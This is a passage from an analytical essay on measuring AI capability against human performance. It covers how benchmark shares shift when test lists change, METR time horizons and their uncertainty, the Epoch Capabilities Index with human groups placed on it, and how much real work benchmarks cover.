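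According to the company, the value on the chart is (X − H)/|S − H|, where X is the result, H is the human score and S is the starting score, which is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The formula works only when a higher score is better, so error rates have to be converted to accuracies first. Otherwise, a system with a lower error rate than people on ImageNet would get a negative value.

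The first system's score does not affect the year a line crosses zero, but it does affect how close the line seems before then. Suppose people score 90 on a test and the best system scores 85. The best system is at −0.1 if the first system scored 40, but at −0.5 if the first system scored 80, although it is 5 points short in both cases.

Our World in Data publishes the same data but names abilities instead of benchmarks, so GLUE becomes "Language understanding" and HellaSwag becomes "Predictive reasoning". These labels are easier for lay readers to understand, but they turn a result on one test into a claim about a whole ability, the inference that Kiela and colleagues had warned against. The data stop in 2023 and the next update is due in January 2027, which is a long gap for this subject. Barton reports that in early 2025 the best models were still behind the accountants whom Claude Opus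 5 now beats on Mercor's scenarios.

The chart in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index covers 2012 to 2025 and uses the best model's score in each year. Stanford HAI places models at or above human level on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. It says they have "reached or approached" that level on GPQA Diamond, MMMU (university-level questions that include images) and AIME (a mathematics competition). They remained below it on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) and OSWorld (tasks in which an AI system operates a computer). On OSWorld, the best model succeeded on 66.3 per cent of tasks and people on 72.35 per cent, so the model scored 0.92 times the human level.

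The other three lines are older tests: SQuAD 2.0, competition mathematics and questions about photographs. If they count as above human level, the share is six of 11 (55 per cent) when "reached or approached" counts as below, and nine of 11 (82 per cent) when it counts as above. This is the most current of the four charts, but even this one describes models from 2025, not late 2026.

### When the list changes

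Suppose AI is above human level on four of ten benchmarks. A year later it has passed human level on two more, and researchers have introduced five hard new benchmarks on which it is still below that level. Some analysts then drop the four benchmarks that AI had beaten the year before.

| List | Above human level | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, first year | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The same ten, a year later | 6 of 10 | 60% |
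| With the five new ones | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Without the first four | 2 of 11 | 18% |

The last three rows cover the same AI systems, yet an analyst could truthfully report that the share rose by half, stayed the same, or fell by more than half.

In general, if the share is s and m benchmarks are added on which AI is behind people, AI has to pass people on s × m others to keep the share from falling. In the example that is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and at a share of 80 per cent it would be 4. A higher share is therefore harder to raise while new tests keep arriving, and a flat line can hide a steady flow of tests on which AI is overtaking people.

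Adding benchmarks to the AI Index chart lowered the share by about 20 points without any change in the models. The 2025 edition had eight benchmarks, which Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* lists, and the 2026 edition added AIME, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. Models were below the human baseline on two of these three. At the end of 2025, the share on the old list was 75 per cent by a strict count of "reached or approached" and 100 per cent by a generous one. On the new list, it was 55 and 82 per cent.

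Dropping old benchmarks is common because they stop being useful for comparing models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest observed level and too similar to tell apart statistically. They left human baselines out of the definition because models can pass people and still differ from one another. A list that drops every saturated benchmark is therefore likely to lose many of the tests on which AI has passed people, and its share above human level will understate progress.

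**A fixed list** is the simplest remedy. The analyst chooses the benchmarks once and keeps them, which gives 40 and then 60 per cent in the example. Any change in the share then comes from the AI systems or from corrected scores. However, a fixed list becomes less informative as AI systems pass human level on its benchmarks. The six Dynabench lines had all crossed human level by 2021, so their share has been 100 per cent ever since and cannot show any later progress.

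**A list fixed by entry year** groups benchmarks by the year they entered the list. In the example, the older group goes from 4 of 10 above human level to 6 of 10, and the new group starts at 0 of 5. Analysts can then compare groups at the same age, for instance by the share of each group that AI had beaten two years after publication. This works well if the groups are large enough, since in a group of five, one benchmark crossing human level moves the share by 20 points.

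**Time-to-crossing analysis** estimates how long AI takes to reach human level after a benchmark appears. Averaging the times only for benchmarks where AI has reached that level biases the estimate towards short times, because it omits the benchmarks where AI is still below it. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it by counting each patient for as long as the study followed them.

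Suppose AI passed people on three benchmarks 1, 2 and 4 years after publication. Three others, now 1, 3 and 5 years old, are still unbeaten. AI took an average of 2.3 years to pass people on the first three. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medicine, works through each year after publication in which AI passed people on a benchmark.

| Years after publication | Benchmarks still in the count | Crossings | Estimated share still unbeaten |
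|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 62% × 1/2 = 31% |

The one-year-old benchmark counts only in the first row, because its second-year result is not yet known. The three-year-old benchmark counts in the first two rows. By this estimate, AI takes four years to reach human level on half of the benchmarks, much longer than the 2.3 years from the simple average.

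The method assumes that unbeaten benchmarks drop out of the count for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. If researchers stop testing models on a benchmark because progress seems hopeless, the estimated time is too short. They can avoid this by continuing to run new systems on old tests. Progress can also resume after a long pause. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes benchmarks whose scores rose steadily, others that levelled off, and some that stayed flat and then jumped.

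The starting date also needs a definition. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AlexNet passed a beginner's level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and another program passed a high human level in 2015 with 4.5 per cent, so crossing the human range took three years. Reaching the upper end took 17 years if the count starts from LeNet, a 1998 image classifier that AI Impacts describes as pioneering.

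For a yearly headline figure, grouping benchmarks by the year they entered the list seems the best compromise, because new tests can be added without lowering the figure for old ones. The time-to-crossing estimate is better for judging whether AI is passing human level faster than it used to, if the list has enough benchmarks.

### How benchmarks get onto the list

Benchmark designers usually want tests that current models fail, so new benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, consists of tasks on which earlier models had scored below people, so for those models the share above human level was zero by design. Adding tests on which AI is still behind lowers the share even if AI has improved at everything people do.

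Selecting questions this way also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a large set of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. If the designers keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0 on the test and the second scores 80 per cent, although neither is better. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the gap is usually smaller, but part of any rapid early progress on such a test may come from the selection.

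The human baseline can fall too. Kiela and colleagues cite a reading test on which human performance declined as the designers used stronger models to choose the questions. Mercor's accounting scenarios are a clearer case, because many accountants also failed the requirements meant to make AI models fail. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average by spring 2025, well over a year before Mercor published it, so AI was already above the human level when the benchmark joined the list of human comparisons. Barton expects tests to move further towards work that no single person could finish in a reasonable time.

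Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Akhtar and colleagues describe human baselines as often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Analysts usually leave out benchmarks without one, but this may bias the share, because benchmarks with a human baseline probably differ from the rest. An analyst can instead show the possible range. If AI is above human level on six benchmarks, below it on four, and five have no baseline, the share is 60 per cent of the ten that can be compared. Over all 15, it is between 40 per cent (6/15) and 73 per cent (11/15).

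### Near-duplicates and weights

A simple count weights every benchmark equally, even those that test almost the same thing. The 12 benchmarks in the Contextual AI chart include two versions of SQuAD, as well as GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. AI had passed people on all four by 2023. If each pair counts as one benchmark, the minimum share above human level falls from seven of 12 (58 per cent) to five of ten (50 per cent).

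The formula for a weighted share is

share = (sum of the weights of benchmarks with r > 1) / (sum of all the weights)

In the example, each benchmark in a pair has a weight of one half, and every other benchmark has a weight of 1. Grouping benchmarks takes some judgement, so an analyst should fix the groups before seeing which benchmarks have passed human level.

Even tests with different subjects may carry overlapping information. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across domains that seem unrelated. If the results of 11 benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.5 with one another, an average over them is as uncertain as one over 11/(1 + 10 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent benchmarks. Several lines crossing in the same year may therefore reflect one improvement that affected all of them. (Epoch AI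 instead fits a single scale to many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* being the list of 59, which includes old and new versions of the same mathematics test.)

Weights can also represent economic value. The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) is a set of freelance projects, such as 3D models and videos, that clients had paid people to do. Its main score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI system's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system scored 2.5 per cent at the launch in October 2025. According to Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers also add up the value of the projects that each system completes successfully.

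The two measures can differ widely because the average project was worth $632.60 and the median project $200. For example, nine projects at $200 and one at $4,526 have the same average and median. A system that completes only the nine small ones has a share of 90 per cent by number of projects and 28 per cent by value.

### Coverage of real work

Weighting by value works only for tasks that some benchmark covers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, estimates how much work benchmarks cover. Mercor took 29 benchmarks in which AI systems carry out tasks and had a language model match each benchmark prompt to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. A task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

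By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (5 per cent) and at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The coverage is also uneven.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 (69%) |
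| Office and administration | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 (15%) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 (13%) |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. Within law, the benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect both kinds of work to a similar degree. *AI Agents for Human Work*, which uses a similar method, finds that benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on programming, while 92.4 per cent of employment is in other fields.

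Mercor acknowledges several biases in its map. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software engineering. It chose only benchmarks that leading models had not yet saturated, so it may have missed tasks that AI already does well. For the same reason, the share of these 29 benchmarks above human level would understate what AI can do.

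EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports on a Stanford working paper in which researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that O*NET doesn't list. Benchmarks may cover some of these tasks, but adding them to the list would probably lower the covered fraction further.

These figures limit how well a share of benchmarks can represent a share of human work. If benchmarks cover 10 per cent of working hours and AI is above human level on 60 per cent of those, that is 6 per cent of all working hours. The benchmarks don't cover the other 90 per cent, so the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent. Better human baselines or a better formula for r would hardly narrow this range, but testing AI and people on tasks from the uncovered occupations would.

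## Whether equal multiples mean equal capability

An AI system that transcribes speech twice as fast as people and one that answers twice as many chemistry questions as people both have a multiple of 2. An unweighted average treats the two results as equal, but they may be very unequal achievements. If so, a rising average can't show how fast AI is becoming more capable.

### Order without size

In a 2026 essay on measures of AI capability, Gregory Lewis argued that benchmark scores can show which system is better but not how much better. The score has to reflect the skill being tested, such as answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both relationships can be loose and still support a ranking, since a student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better than one who gets four. They would have to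 be almost exact to show the size of the difference, so those two scores do not establish that the first student is 50 per cent better at mathematics.

The same scores can support opposite claims about progress. Suppose three successive systems answer 50, 80 and 95 per cent of a test's questions correctly.

| Way of stating the results | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
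| Correct answers | 50% | 80% | 95% | from 1 to 2 (30 points against 15) |
| Errors | 50% | 20% | 5% | from 2 to 3 (a factor of 4 against 2.5) |
| Base-10 log odds | 0 | 0.60 | 1.28 | from 2 to 3 (0.68 against 0.60) |

All three rows put the systems in the same order, but progress slows in the first row and speeds up in the other two. Capability could also be any other increasing function of the score, and the test results can't show which. Lewis thinks the function probably differs between tasks. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, so most of its value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs could change the world even with a low success rate, and raising that rate would matter less.

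### Time, winning odds and percentages

Time has a true zero, so ratios of speed are meaningful, but a multiple of speed isn't necessarily the same multiple of capability. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but Lewis points out that running speed is only loosely related to being good at football. The greatest players don't run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals, though their earnings and championships can differ by more than that. The same problem applies to the speed of an AI system. A provider can double it by using more computing power, which adds 0.30 to the log multiple for speed without changing the answers.

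Winning odds also form a ratio scale. In the model behind Elo ratings, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. But the odds depend on the rules of the contest. A player who wins 60 per cent of single games has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the games are independent, that player wins 65 per cent of best-of-three matches (odds of 1.8) and 71 per cent of best-of-seven matches (odds of 2.5). Between single games and best-of-seven matches, the log multiple more than doubles, from +0.18 to +0.39, although neither player has improved. The best chess programs never lose to people, which makes their odds infinite. Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

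Percentages are the weakest of the three. The ratio between the two students with six and four correct answers is 1.5 if we compare successes and 2.25 if we compare odds, and neither figure measures their mathematical ability.

### What the objection leaves intact

A ratio of times or costs is still meaningful as a comparison of time or money. On Mercor's accounting scenarios, Claude Opus 5's cost per criterion met was one forty-ninth of the accountants'. An employer can use that figure without deciding whether the model is 49 times as capable.

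METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has built a measure on this principle called the "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI system is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain because it comes from two contributors' recollections and an AI model's estimates, but an error in it would change only the dollar values and would not affect what the measure means by capability.

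If an AI system scores above the human baseline on a task, it stays above the baseline when an analyst squares the scores, takes their logarithms or rescales them in any other way that preserves their order. The share of tasks above human level therefore doesn't depend on the formula for r. Averages can rank systems differently after such a rescaling. This includes the geometric mean, even though changing the units doesn't affect its ranking.

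ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, which can change which system ranks first when results are combined. Suppose system P completes its levels with half as many actions as system Q, and Q is three times as fast as P on another benchmark. By the geometric mean of the plain ratios, Q leads by a factor of √(3/2), or about 1.22. Squaring the ARC-AGI-3 ratio raises P's advantage there from 2 to 4, so P leads by a factor of √(4/3), or about 1.15, as long as both systems stay below the scoring cap.

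### Human working time as a scale

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task on which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how fast the system works or how long it can keep working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

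METR calculates the horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task.
2. The AI system attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.

The curve is a logistic regression, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

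ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for stronger systems, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4, β = 0.5 and t in minutes, the horizon is 2^8, or 256 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Natural log odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
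| 64 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | −1 | 27% |

The same system's 80 per cent horizon is only about 37 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate. A 50 per cent horizon is also an average, and the chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

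A time horizon has a true zero and allows multiples, so it seems to provide what Lewis asks for. His objection concerns what the multiples mean. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 426-minute increase exceeds 293 minutes, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

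On a base-10 log scale, the update looks ordinary, at +0.39 (a factor of 2.45). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model. The increase from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 is a factor of about 8,800, or +3.94, so the update is about a tenth as large on the log scale.

Lewis finds the log scale more plausible because the time people need multiplies as a task gets harder for them. He compares a child learning multiplication with a doctoral student in mathematics. Their times on the same problem could differ by a factor of thousands, but few people would say the student is thousands of times as capable. He also notes that METR's horizons roughly double with every extra 6 per cent of the tasks a model completes. The same results can therefore appear as a straight line in the raw score or an exponential curve in the horizon.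 Someone who cares about replacing hours of labour has reason to measure in hours.

### A tenfold jump that is easier than another

Even on the log scale, equal distances may represent unequal gains. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The original formula uses log₂(t) to convert human time into difficulty for AI, which gives a straight line on the log scale. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible increasing curve. Their curve is close to straight for very short and for long tasks, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means difficulty barely rises over that range.

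Tasks that take people 5 minutes are therefore about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 20. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did. The choice of curve matters most when comparing older models, whose horizons lay in the flat region (GPT-4's was about 4 minutes).

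The human times themselves are uncertain. About four people attempted a typical task, and for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. In ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user of that name recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14 per cent wider.
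- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.
- Recruiting people who were all faster or all slower, by as much as individuals typically differ, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent throughout. As with any human baseline, an error shared by all the human times cancels out in the ratios between systems, but an error that grows with task length does not. If METR's strongest recruits attempted the hardest tasks, the doubling time would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

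### METR's 2026 results

METR extended its set of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) put the doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. By spring, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks, so the tasks no longer set an upper limit on the estimates. Lee reports a 95 per cent range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range spans 1.12 units on a base-10 log scale, nearly three times the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

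According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the set of tasks it used.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year, or +1 on the log scale.

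In the same update, the models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A horizon of a week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers.

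METR had long given similar warnings. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need far less time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR on other ways its tasks differ from real ones, including that they involve no other people or agents and penalize mistakes only slightly. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

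OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that their 50 per cent horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was three hours or less, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The kind of work mattered as much as its length, with success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

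Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap comes from the human baseline, because experts who know a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hired. If the difference were tenfold, the messiness of real work would have to explain the remaining factor of three or four.

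### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes another route, which does without a human unit. Instead of averaging ratios, it estimates one capability number for each model from all the benchmarks that anyone has run it on. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the capability of the AI model, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
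- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C. Epoch AI compares the two numbers to the ratings of chess players and chess puzzles.
- α is the benchmark's slope. A steep benchmark separates weak models from strong ones over a narrow range of C.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D is predicted to score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues set α = 1 and D = 0 for one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, and fitted the other values to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated C = 2.65 for GPT-5, which gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93 per cent. For GPT-4, C = 1.60 gives 83 per cent.

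The formula also implies that equal multiples mean equal differences in capability only on benchmarks with the same slope. The natural log of a model's odds on a benchmark is α(C − D), where α is the slope, so when two models take the same benchmark, the log of their odds ratio is α times the difference in C. GPT-5 is 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4. On WinoGrande, which has a slope of 1, that is an odds ratio of e^1.05, or 2.9. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, it is e^3.15, or 23. Under the formula, the two multiples represent the same advance in capability, so averaging them without adjusting for the slopes would mix two units.

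The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings, so ratios of C itself are meaningless. Epoch AI has since changed the scale, and GPT-5 now scores 150.

Lewis's main complaint about the index is that differences in C are meaningful only if the formula is right. Under the S-shaped function, the step from 50 to 73 per cent is as large as the step from 73 to 88 per cent on the same benchmark. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would give steps of different sizes. Designers also keep making benchmarks that suit current models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. He suspects that this shift, rather than faster progress, explains at least part of an acceleration in the index in 2024.

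This doubt affects any claim about how fast AI is improving. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that, on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95 per cent range was 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a point near the top of that index represented about half as much capability as a point lower down, the models' progress would not have sped up. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement.

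Ho and colleagues also found that, for models measured on both scales, the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the index score. This gives about 3 hours for GPT-5. Each one-unit increase in C multiplies the horizon by about 40. The index therefore rises in a nearly straight line while horizons rise exponentially, as Lewis would expect if the two scales summarize similar data in different ways.

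### Placing people on the index

A capability of 2.65 doesn't by itself show how a model compares with human level, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were AI models. It estimated each group's C from scores that other researchers had published for people on the same benchmarks. The last two columns of the table give the results as odds relative to the average person.

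| Group | C | Odds relative to average human, slope 1 | Odds relative to average human, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 7.3 | 54 |
| GPT-5 (in this analysis) | 2.81 | 9.6 | 92 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 11 | 130 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 54 | 2,900 |

GPT-5 performs between the level of a single expert and that of a committee, but its multiple of an average person's performance depends on the benchmark's slope.

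This sensible order appeared only after the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both domain experts and skilled generalists, because the formula estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, which make up nearly all the data. Common-sense and visual puzzles that AI models failed got a high D, and average people did well on them. Three volunteers scored 100 per cent on one such test, VPCT. Skilled generalists mostly took science tests, and on GPQA Diamond they scored 22 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

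Suppose a puzzle test has a slope of 1, and its difficulty is 3 because AI models do badly on it. Average people who score 80 per cent on it get C = 3 + ln 4, or 4.39. Experts who score 50 per cent on a science test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2 get C = 2. The experts could probably solve the puzzles too, but they did not take that test. The lab tried filling such gaps with estimated scores, which moved most expert groups back above average people, though the latter still ranked higher than they should.

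Removing the eight benchmarks restores the expected order among people, but it also removes the tests on which people did best relative to AI. The finding that models passed domain experts in 2025 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests. Most human groups also had only two to four scores each.

Some people think no single scale can work. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (Expertium, 2025) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. No human has that combination of abilities. A commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 had met the same request, and that one scale will describe the overall trend well enough if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years. By late 2026 that failure is out of date, but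 AI abilities are still uneven.

### Four abilities instead of one

In the summer of 2026, the lab replaced the single C with four abilities per model. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
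| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | below people, but nobody has tested the newest models |

These results depend on assumptions, because only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The calculations didn't settle on one answer until the lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and assumed that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. The sensible order of the human groups is therefore partly assumed. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, AI was about to pass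 every human group on agentic tasks but was still below average people on fluid intelligence.

The lead in science should also be read narrowly. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, experts scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. The lab attributes such results more to recall across a whole field than to an ability to do research.

Another approach, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), starts from the questions instead of the scores. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by how much each one demands on 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly. Adding new models doesn't change the old models' scores, as it can on Epoch's index. Each level also has a description. On the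 knowledge dimensions, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to an undergraduate degree and level 5 to graduate study.

These steps may not be equal in size. The exception is a dimension called Volume, which is roughly a logarithm of the time a competent person would need, with each level above the lowest representing a factor of ten.

Romero and colleagues tried to tie the ADeLe levels to the world's population. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered that extrapolation too fragile and used actual test results instead. It took 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds, with the share of students who answered each correctly. From these it constructed two hypothetical students, one at the median and one at about the top 20 per cent. AI models overtook the stronger student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of abilities where the comparison was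 possible.

At least one model has now exceeded level 5 on every dimension, but the set has no questions above that level, so higher scores are extrapolations. The comparison covered 21 models, none from Anthropic's Claude family, and used only text questions answered without tools.

### Equal index scores on real work

If the single-number formula were exact, two models with the same C would get the same score on every benchmark, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions in 2025. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

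A larger gap appeared in November 2026, when Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although Zvi notes in *AI #195* that the two models match on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ratio between their averages on the tasks is 1.3 by successes, 1.9 by errors and 2.5 by odds, whereas their equal index scores would predict 1 for all three.

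None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Benchmarks whose questions each have a single checkable answer rarely test for these weaknesses of judgement, which are like the ones METR found that month.
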